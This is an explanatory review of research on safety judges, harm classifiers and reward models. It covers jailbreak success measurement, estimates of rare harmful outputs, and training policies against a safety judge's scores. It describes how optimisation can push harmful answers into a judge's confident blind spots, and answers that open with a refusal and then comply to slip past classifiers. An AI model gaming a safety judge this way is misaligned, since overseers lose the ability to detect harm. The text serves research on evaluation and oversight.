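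The best LLM judge scored 0.750 out of 1, and the best specially trained classifier in the results table scored 0.613. ROUGE, a much older measure that counts the words an answer shares with a reference text, scored 0.823. The reference must be a known harmful answer, which limits ROUGE's use on new requests.

Requiring a classifier to get all four harmful answers to a request right makes it look worse than it may be in practice. WildGuard, an open harm classifier, ranked all four as more harmful than a plain refusal for 58% of requests. A yes-or-no classifier that catches 87% of harmful answers would catch all four for only 57% of requests if its misses were independent.

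It is more worrying that the classifiers err in both directions. One LLM judge gave empty agreement an average harm score of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it was instructed to treat such answers as safe. LlamaGuard, another classifier, gave an average of 0.08 to harmful content presented as an example of what not to do.

Together, these errors can reverse a comparison between two attacks. Suppose each attack is tried 100 times. Attack A produces 20 openly harmful answers and 40 empty agreements, while attack B produces 50 harmful answers, all presented as educational examples. A judge that flags every openly harmful answer, every empty agreement and a tenth of the educational examples would give success rates of 60% for A and 5% for B, when the true rates are 20% and 50%.

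Success rates also depend on how many answers the evaluators collect for each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

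With so many samples, even a very low false-alarm rate matters. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. But the Olmo result suggests that false alarms explain only a small part of the Llama figure. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate of 2 in 100,000 would explain all of Olmo's 17.9%, while explaining Llama's 74.0% would take more than 13 in 100,000. This assumes that the judge makes similar errors on both models' answers.

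### Composite harm scores

Some benchmarks combine several judgements into one harm score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, assembled 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines and tested 31 language models and research agents. Their score for each answer is

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8}.$$

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the system refused and 1 if it answered. E rates how complete and workable the answer is, and N rates how much it adds to what is already public, both from 1 to 4. A refusal therefore scores 0, and an answer scores between H/4 and H.

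If the classifier mistakes the most harmful possible answer to a question of severity 5 for a refusal, the score falls from 5 to 0, however accurate the other ratings are. The opposite mistake changes the score less, because a refusal mistaken for an answer would score 1.25 instead of 0 if E and N were both at their minimum.

A safety flag computed from harm scores may miss answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Yang and colleagues found that one LLM judge gave an average score of 4.01 out of 5 to harmful answers from an attack that produces this pattern, lower than the 4.66 it gave to answers that merely repeated the request.

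The same error in flagging refusals distorts some models' average harm scores more than others'. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of the questions, and its average score was 0.597 over all questions and 3.372 over those it answered. If the classifier had wrongly marked o3's answers to 2% of all questions as refusals, and those answers were as harmful as its others, its true average over all questions would be 11% higher. For GPT-5.4, which refused 18.8%, the true average would be about 2.5% higher.

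Which of the two models looks safer depends on whether the average includes refusals. o3 has the lower average harm score over all questions (0.597 against 1.440 for GPT-5.4), but GPT-5.4 has the lower average over the questions each model answered (1.783 against 3.372 for o3). Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a high refusal rate can hide dangerous answers. However, o3 answered only 18% of the questions and GPT-5.4 answered 81%, so the averages over answered questions cover different sets of questions. Comparing the models on questions that both answered would be fairer.

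The composite can also rise when one of its parts falls. The research agent o3 Deep Research refused only 45.0% of questions. Its overall average was 1.601, 168% higher than o3's, but its average over answered questions was 13% lower. Readers can see this only if researchers report the parts as well as the total.

The formula also includes value judgments that are not based on any label in the data. For example, a nearly useless answer to a question of severity 5 scores 1.25, while the most harmful possible answer to a question of severity 1 scores only 1.

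To check the ratings, Li and colleagues had three doctoral candidates rate answers to 173 questions. The raters agreed much better on E and N (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 and 0.77) than on a single overall harm rating (0.57), which supports splitting the judgement into parts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The automated composite reached 0.774 on a similar measure of agreement with the experts, compared with 0.407 for the best alternative using the same language model. However, the expert composite applies the same formula to the experts' ratings of E and N. The test therefore favours the automated composite and provides little evidence about whether the formula weighs harm correctly.

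In a separate test, the researchers changed critical values in the answers so that the instructions no longer worked, and the composite fell by 27%. Adding safety warnings to otherwise unchanged answers changed the composite by only 4%, but lowered the score from StrongReject, an older method, by 54%.

### Rare harmful answers

A model that gives one harmful answer in every 100,000 would give 10,000 in a billion answers. An evaluator using ordinary sampling would need about a million answers to find ten harmful ones.

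Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They want the probability that a harm classifier h flags the policy's answer to a given prompt. Instead of sampling from the policy π, they sample from a modified version q that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference:

$$\hat{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot\mid x).$$

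Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under π and 1 in 10 under q, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 answers from q then contains about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/10,000. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000, which matches the probability under π.

The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every answer that π can. But if q very rarely produces some type of harmful answer that π gives, most estimates will miss that type and come out too low. To reduce this risk, the researchers mix q with the original model and search for settings that make the estimates less variable. They need access to the model's weights to build q.

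With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful answer on average when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm. It therefore provides little evidence about whether much smaller estimates, some of them below one in a billion, are accurate.

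Importance sampling estimates how often the classifier flags an answer, so it doesn't correct the classifier's errors. Suppose 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. In a million answers, it flags about 1,000 harmless ones and at most 10 harmful ones. Even a perfect estimate of the flag rate would be about 100 times the true rate of harmful answers.

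In a small sample, the same problem can go unnoticed. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers from q are ordinary harmless answers, each half as likely under q as under π, giving each a weight of about 2. A single false alarm among them adds 0.002 to the estimate, or 200 times the true rate. But there is a 61% chance of no false alarm among these 500 answers, and then the estimate looks about right. Evaluators can catch the problem by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights, since a few of them may account for most of the estimate.

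People have to label some unflagged answers to find harm that the classifier missed. Drawing these answers from q helps because more of them are harmful. To show directly with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, people would have to label about 300,000 harmless answers and find no false alarms.

Rewording a request can also greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original to 28% for the riskiest version. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the increase somewhat, but is very unlikely to explain a roughly two-million-fold difference.

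A single request is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of risk over many requests. If a share F(τ) of requests has a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1% of requests exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 500 new requests will exceed it is 99%. Forecasts from 30% of the reworded requests closely matched the results on the other 70%. This test was easy because the split was random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides. Predicting the risk of entirely new topics would be harder.

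*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events across prompts instead of across answers to one prompt. Its method searches in stages for prompts that produce increasingly extreme behaviour, then multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. The paper applies this method to very long and very repetitive answers, which a program can measure exactly, so it doesn't need a fallible harm judge. If developers used the method with a harm score, the search would move towards prompts whose answers the score overrates, much as best-of-n favours overrated answers. The estimated probabilities also apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, and the paper warns against reading them as rates in actual use.

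### A safety judge as a training reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a judge's errors when a policy trains on the judge's scores. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. A developer can save money by accepting Jev's verdict when it is confident and sending other answers to a more expensive judge. The second judge then never checks a harmful answer that Jev confidently rates as safe, which Lee and colleagues call a confident miss.

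One proposal has four stages of validation. Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the judge's question. The developer also picks the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of the judge's confident verdicts on 100 labelled answers are correct. Next, the developer compares the judge with human labels on existing answers to see which way it errs. During training, two other judges measure the harm that the reward judge misses, without affecting the reward. Finally, people label a sample of answers from the end of training.

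The first stage gave a threshold of 0.93. In the offline stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) but never confidently flagged a harmless one. More than 97% of its confident verdicts were correct, because most of the 1,609 test answers were harmless.

Jev was also well calibrated, with an average gap of about 1.4 percentage points between its probabilities and the labels. A well-calibrated judge can still make confident misses. If a judge gives 1,200 answers a 2.5% chance of being harmful, and that probability is accurate, 30 of them are harmful. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful answers, but 63% of all answers would then need a second judge.

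Other classifiers made many of the same mistakes. Of the 30 answers Jev missed, Llama-Guard-3 also confidently missed 15 and WildGuard 16 when each classifier could refer the same share of answers to a second judge. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have shared about 3. A later version of Jev had 29 confident misses, so the update didn't remove the weakness.

For the training stage, Lee and colleagues used two policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each trained for 300 steps. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 − p. The main reference judge was Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. They tracked two quantities:

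$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful answers}}, \qquad \text{amount}=\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all answers to harmful prompts}}.$$

The amount equals the share multiplied by the rate of harmful answers, so the amount can fall while the share rises. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, as measured by Qwen3Guard. In the yes-or-no runs, the reward was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

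| Reward | Harmful answers | Share confidently missed | Amount confidently missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

Under the main reference judge, the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Missed harm rose as a share of total harm in most of these runs, because training reduced detected harm faster than missed harm. A developer who tracked only the share might conclude that the policy was learning to exploit Jev.

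With the yes-or-no reward, the amount of harm the judge couldn't detect rose significantly in both runs, but the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5%. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have accepted the reward even though it was increasing undetected harm.

The difference may arise because cutting the score at 0.5 discards information. Answers with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.45 get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safer one. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward among eight answers to the same prompt. On the Llama policy, all eight rewards were equal for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability. This doesn't explain why harm shifted towards confident misses. The increase in confident misses was significant only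 on medical and mental-health prompts under the main reference judge, and the change on those prompts was not significant under the second, gpt-oss-120b.

The result also depended on the reference judge when WildGuard supplied the reward. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, but by gpt-oss-120b's labels it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the answers behind this increase opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers late in training as unsafe. No one checked these answers by hand, so it is unclear which judge was right.

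Two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Among 60 answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial, the final human label was harmful for only 13.3%. Automated reference labels can therefore greatly overstate missed harm, but they can also omit some of it. About 0.1% of the answers that both judges passed were harmful, but answers passed by both were far more common. By a rough calculation, they contained about as much harm as the answers that Jev confidently passed, Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe and people confirmed as harmful. Each side of that comparison rests on only two harmful answers.

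The final labels marked a total of ten confidently passed answers as harmful. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in these experiments, flagged none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are much stronger models, both flagged the same one and no others. This suggests that a stronger judge would not remove the shared errors, but the labels are uncertain. The two people agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, and they never both called any of the ten harmful.

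The 11 runs support the optimistic view, because training reduced the missed harm even though the judge had a known weakness. But a refusal earns nearly the full reward on a harmful prompt, so a policy can easily raise its score without finding the judge's errors. The result may not hold for larger models, longer training or tasks where refusing is not enough.

The yes-or-no runs are evidence against the optimistic view, since the same judge, with the same offline errors, gave opposite results depending on how the developer turned its score into a reward. The judges' shared errors weaken the evidence on both sides, because harm that the reference judge also misses isn't counted. Human labels from both early and late in training would directly test whether missed harm rose or fell, but Lee and colleagues collected them only from the end of training.

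## Testing whether a score transfers to another target

Lee and colleagues learned how Jev's errors behaved under training only by training policies on its scores. Most developers would like to know this before they pay to train a policy. They usually rely on a reward model's pairwise accuracy on a public benchmark, and several research groups have measured how well that accuracy predicts the results of using the model.

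### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each of the ten in turn as the reference and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the imperfect model's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible gain that it delivered:

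$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J^*(\pi_r)-J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi_{r^*})-J^*(\pi_0)}.$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π_r is the policy optimised for the imperfect model, and π_{r\*} is the policy optimised for the reference with the same settings. If π_{r\*} raises the average reference score from 1 to 3 and π_r raises it to 2.5, the share is 75%.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. The Pearson correlations were 0.75 and 0.64, so a linear fit on accuracy explains 57% of the variation in the share under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could have quite different shares.

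The 90 pairs provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would, because they all come from ten reward models and reuse the same ten policies. The reward models also share a starting model and a set of prompts and answers, and differ only in how many labels Wen and colleagues reversed. Reward models from different laboratories differ in many more ways, so accuracy could predict their effects less well.

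Theory gives one reason to expect a close relationship. In the earlier example with independent, normally distributed errors, accuracy alone determines how much of a rise in score is real. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form. With accuracy a, the real share of the rise is

$$\sin^2\!\big(180^\circ\times(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

In the experiments, some pairs lay far from this curve. With one reference, the reference score hardly fell as the number of draws grew, but with another it fell for nearly every imperfect model, including some about as accurate as models tested with the first reference. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model's errors only reduce a gain or reverse it.

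How well accuracy predicts the result also depends on the choice of test answers. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the test paired middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, which moves the policy further, pairs of excellent and middling answers worked better. Drawing the test answers from the policy to be optimised raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.

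With five answers per prompt instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error was a very poor predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is expected for best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### When a better score gives a worse policy

RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of mild selection well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard test sets. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

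They drew the answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model the Allen Institute for AI had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They also tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were then correct that choosing among them made little difference. The figure of 0.87 therefore comes from selecting among a fairly weak model's answers, using reward models that range widely in quality.

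Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, and the table shows eight of them. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two preference datasets. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their values can't be compared with each other. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
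|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

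The reward models that scored 68.5 and 49.8 produced almost equally good policies, which scored 59.8 and 60.2 respectively. The reward model that scored 72.6 was the best of the 17 at picking answers, but training on its scores improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and trained performance is about 0.72. It falls to 0.21 without the worst model, whose labels Malik and colleagues had deliberately reversed. Among the nine models that started from a Tulu model, used Tulu data and had a reasonable benchmark score, the correlation is −0.26. Nine models are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, since a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.5, but the benchmark was no useful help in choosing among them.

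The narrow range of quality among the reward models only partly explains the low correlation, although a narrow range always lowers a correlation. Among the same nine models, benchmark score has a correlation of 0.71 with best-of-16 performance, though this falls to 0.35 without the weakest model. Over this range, a more accurate reward model improves best-of-16 performance at least a little, while PPO brought all nine policies to between 59.5 and 60.7.

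Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results of the Llama-based reward models to their lineage. The policy and the first four reward models in the table come from the Tulu family. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has the same base model as Tulu, but Meta trained it further in a different way. In a fairly controlled comparison, three reward models were trained on the same Tulu data with the same learning rate and number of passes. The two that started from Tulu produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. The one that started from Llama produced a policy that scored 56.4, even though the reward model's own benchmark score was about 10 points higher.

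Policies also scored lower when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had this mismatch, although they started from Tulu, and their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5.

It is less clear why lineage matters so much. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by the language model they started from, or by related models. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards answers typical of another model, but they did not test whether this caused the loss. The gap remained when they repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty. Other benchmarks failed in the same way, so the problem is not specific to RewardBench 2.

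They advise using the top reward model's training recipe on one's own language model rather than downloading the top reward model.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Some reward models write an explanation before they give a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tests whether the explanation helps predict the result of training. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists.

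Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write or assemble a reference explanation for each pair of answers in three benchmarks. They then had it check whether each reward model's explanation included the same decisive points. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation pass.

This might matter for training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the better answer in 74.7% and 74.1% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. But when RRM-32B was right, its explanation failed the check 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on the test tasks, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

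Across the reward models tested, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.366 with the trained policy's average performance, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.947. The differences were similar on the other two benchmarks.

These correlations appear to be calculated from seven reward models. Lai and colleagues give policy results for six, and adding RRM-32B as the seventh reproduces both correlations exactly if its policy is assumed to average about 54.8. If the seven points were independent, a 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.9 for the first correlation and from about 0.7 to 0.99 for the second. But they are not independent, because six of the reward models are versions of two language models.

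Without RRM-32B, the correlation is 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so this one reward model accounts for most of the difference between them. RRM-32B is a real failure that label accuracy did not detect, but one failure cannot show how often the fidelity score would detect others.

Changing the reward models gives stronger evidence. Lai and colleagues trained one pair, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to give correct verdicts, and another pair to give correct verdicts with matching explanations. They kept all other settings the same.

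| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and explanation | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and explanation | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

At both model sizes, supervising the explanation produced a policy more than 2 points better than supervising the verdict alone. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied little. On RewardBench 2, the verdict-only model was 6.5 points more accurate than the untrained one but produced a slightly worse policy.

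Fidelity does not perfectly predict policy performance in the table either. At 14 billion parameters, verdict-only training lowered fidelity by 4.4 points, yet the policy improved by 0.3 points. Differences that small may be chance. Because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, the score partly measures similarity to Gemini's reasoning, and a sound explanation that uses a different argument can fail.

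### A direct test of the average

When the derived quantity is a model's average score, a developer can test for transfer directly. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, do this in two steps. They first label some of a base policy's answers and fit a curve f that converts the judge's score S into the expected label Y. The curve cannot decrease as the score rises, and it can also take into account a feature X, such as answer length.

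They then apply the curve to answers from a new policy π′ and check it against a few new labels. The check rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f(S,X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[Y-f(S,X)\big].$$

The left side is the error in the estimated average. The right side is the mean residual, the average amount by which the labels exceed the predictions. If the mean residual for the new policy is zero, the converted scores give the correct average, even if they describe individual answers badly. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing this with 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the test rejects a mean residual of zero, the developer should fit a new curve or decline to report an absolute level for that policy.

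The test can fail even on the same prompts, if the new policy writes in a style that the judge overrates.

The method assumes that the new labels are a representative sample of the new policy's answers and that the labels measure what the developer cares about. The judge's errors can depend on the policy as long as they average to zero after conversion, which is a much weaker condition than the Rogan-Gladen correction requires.

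Landesberg and Narayan ran this test on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five policies: a base 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a policy that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the results show agreement between two language models, not agreement with people.

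Without conversion, 95% intervals around the judge's averages contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. With conversion and an allowance for uncertainty in the curve, about 95% did. These figures leave out the unhelpful policy. Conversion improved rankings much less. Raw scores already put 90.9% of pairs of policies in the right order, and the best conversion, which included answer length, reached 94.4%.

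The curve from the base policy passed the test on three of the other policies. It failed on the unhelpful one, where the mean residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the converted scores were far too high. The policy still ranked last, so the scores would have been adequate for a developer who needed only the ranking.

This case is easy because the policy was designed to give bad answers and the bias was very large. Smaller biases take many more labels to detect. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 labels, the test would miss a true bias of 0.03 about two times in three. To detect a bias of 0.02 with 80% probability, a developer would need nearly 800 labels. A pass on a small sample is therefore weak evidence, and it is better to report the interval for the mean residual than just whether the test passed. Landesberg and Narayan also used a stricter significance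 threshold because they tested several policies at once, which reduces false alarms but makes a biased score more likely to pass.

A smaller real failure occurred when GPT-4o mini judged its own answers to programming problems. The mean residual was −0.065, so its scores were still too high on average after conversion.

The method also fails when the share of good answers in the labelled data differs from the share in the target. Suppose good answers receive a score of 0.7 three times as often as bad answers do. If half of all answers are good, 75% of those scoring 0.7 are good. If only 30% of all answers are good, the figure drops to 56%, so a curve fitted to that data gives estimates that are too low when half are good. In a separate experiment on preference votes, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve to data with 30% positive labels and applied it to data with about 51%. The estimate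 was 0.14 too low. When they fitted the curve to data with 70% positive labels, the estimate was 0.14 too high.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which allows for a different share of positives, had almost no bias in either case. When the shares matched, the curve was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for the correction. The safer method therefore depends on how the developer obtained the labels.

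The test misses errors that cancel out. Suppose half of the new policy's answers are long and half are short, and the converted scores are 0.1 too high for the long ones and 0.1 too low for the short ones. The mean residual is zero and the average is right, but best-of-n selection on the same scores would still favour the long answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals in each of ten score bands, which catches errors that vary with the score but not those that cancel within a band.

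Once the new labels exist, a developer can correct the estimate by adding the mean residual, much as prediction-powered inference does. Testing is useful only when the developer hopes to reuse one curve for many policies, or for the same policy over several months, without collecting a full set of labels each time.

### From one property to another

The tests so far change the policy or the use but keep the property roughly the same. A reward model may also have to score a property it was never trained to score.

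In a small test of this, Wen and colleagues measured accuracy separately on five kinds of prompt and checked how well each accuracy predicted the gain on each kind under best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the gain on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. Other kinds of prompt were more interchangeable. For example, accuracy on difficult chat prompts predicted the gain on safety prompts slightly better than accuracy on safety prompts did. Under PPO, even the correlation between accuracy and gain on mathematics was only 0.15.

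Changing the training data can also make a reward model better at one property and worse at another. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a Tulu-based reward model trained on Tulu data picked the factually correct answer 74.3% of the time and the on-topic answer 71.3% of the time. When trained on Skywork data instead, it scored 62.9% on factual correctness and 93.7% on staying on topic. The overall benchmark averages were only 3 points apart, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed both of these larger differences.

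Correctness and human preference are also different properties. Across Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlate at 0.89 with accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena, but among the nine good Tulu-based models the correlation is about 0.42.

Rankings of LLM judges change for the same reason. Of the 20 judges and reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro tied for fourth in accuracy on RewardBench 2 but came seventeenth in agreement with human votes. A June 2026 comparison of LLM judges reported shifts of up to 14 places between benchmarks. A large change in rank can reflect a small difference in accuracy. All 20 models in Lai and colleagues' test agreed with between 60% and 70% of the human votes, so a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points could move a model past half of the others.

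Sometimes nobody can label the property of interest, such as whether an answer is right when no available expert could tell, so a direct test is impossible. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed an indirect test in *Generalization Analogies* (2023). They built 69 pairs of training and test sets in which the test set differed from the training set in some important way but still had trustworthy labels. If a training method transfers well across many of these pairs, that is some evidence that it will also transfer to cases people can't check. They collected the 15 hardest pairs into a benchmark called GENIES.

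Reward models did not learn by default to judge whether an answer followed instructions. They favoured personas resembling internet text instead. Methods based on the models' internal representations transferred better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still too often failed to distinguish following instructions from other behaviour that accompanied it in training. The test also assumes that checkable gaps are analogous to uncheckable ones. Success on the 69 checkable gaps is weak evidence about an uncheckable gap that differs from all of them.

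Later results on particular transfers are mixed. In an experiment from August 2026, a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) learned from grading rubrics for science and then graded medical answers with a macro-F1 of 0.718. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The probe had evidently learned something that applied to both fields. The loss from the transfer is the difference between this score and the probe's score on new science answers.

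By contrast, work from March 2026 found near-zero correlations between reward scores for pieces of reasoning and how much the reasoning helped weaker models. For example, a correct proof that skips the routine steps may deserve a high score, but a weaker model may be unable to follow it. What counts as a good answer can stay mostly the same when the subject changes, as from science to medicine, but may not when the purpose changes.

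### What a test must hold fixed

A change in the property, the prompts, the policy, the reward model's lineage or the optimisation method can stop a benchmark score from transferring. If several change at once, a developer can't tell which one caused the failure. The most informative comparisons above change only one thing. Malik and colleagues' matched Tulu and Llama reward models differ in their starting model, and Lai and colleagues' matched pairs differ in what training rewarded.

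A sound way to choose between two reward models for RLHF is to train the same starting policy with each, on the same prompts, and compare the resulting policies using labels from a source independent of both reward models. Scores on a wider scale have more influence at the same KL penalty, so the developer should either put the scores on a common scale and use the same penalty, or compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

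The rule for when to stop also has to match. Malik and colleagues report the best version of each policy over a range of settings, as measured by the final tasks. This is a fair measure of what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline after the peak. A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps might find larger differences between the same reward models.

Chance variation between runs is easy to underestimate. If repeated runs with one reward model gave policies whose performance had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a developer would need about 25 runs with each of two reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues' policies at 59.8 and 60.2 differ by that amount. A single run of each would be enough to notice a gap of 5.9 points, such as the one between 60.4 and 54.5.

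For best-of-n, the trial takes much less work because the policy doesn't change. The developer can draw the planned number of answers, have people label the ones each reward model picks, and compare the labels. Labels on randomly chosen answers, such as those for the mean-residual test, can't be used instead.

A test that holds everything fixed is a small version of the intended use and takes much of the same compute. A benchmark is still worth running first because it can eliminate the worst candidates with little compute. For example, the reward model that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 lowered its policy's performance from 54.1 to 38.0, and the benchmark score would have been enough to reject it without a training run.
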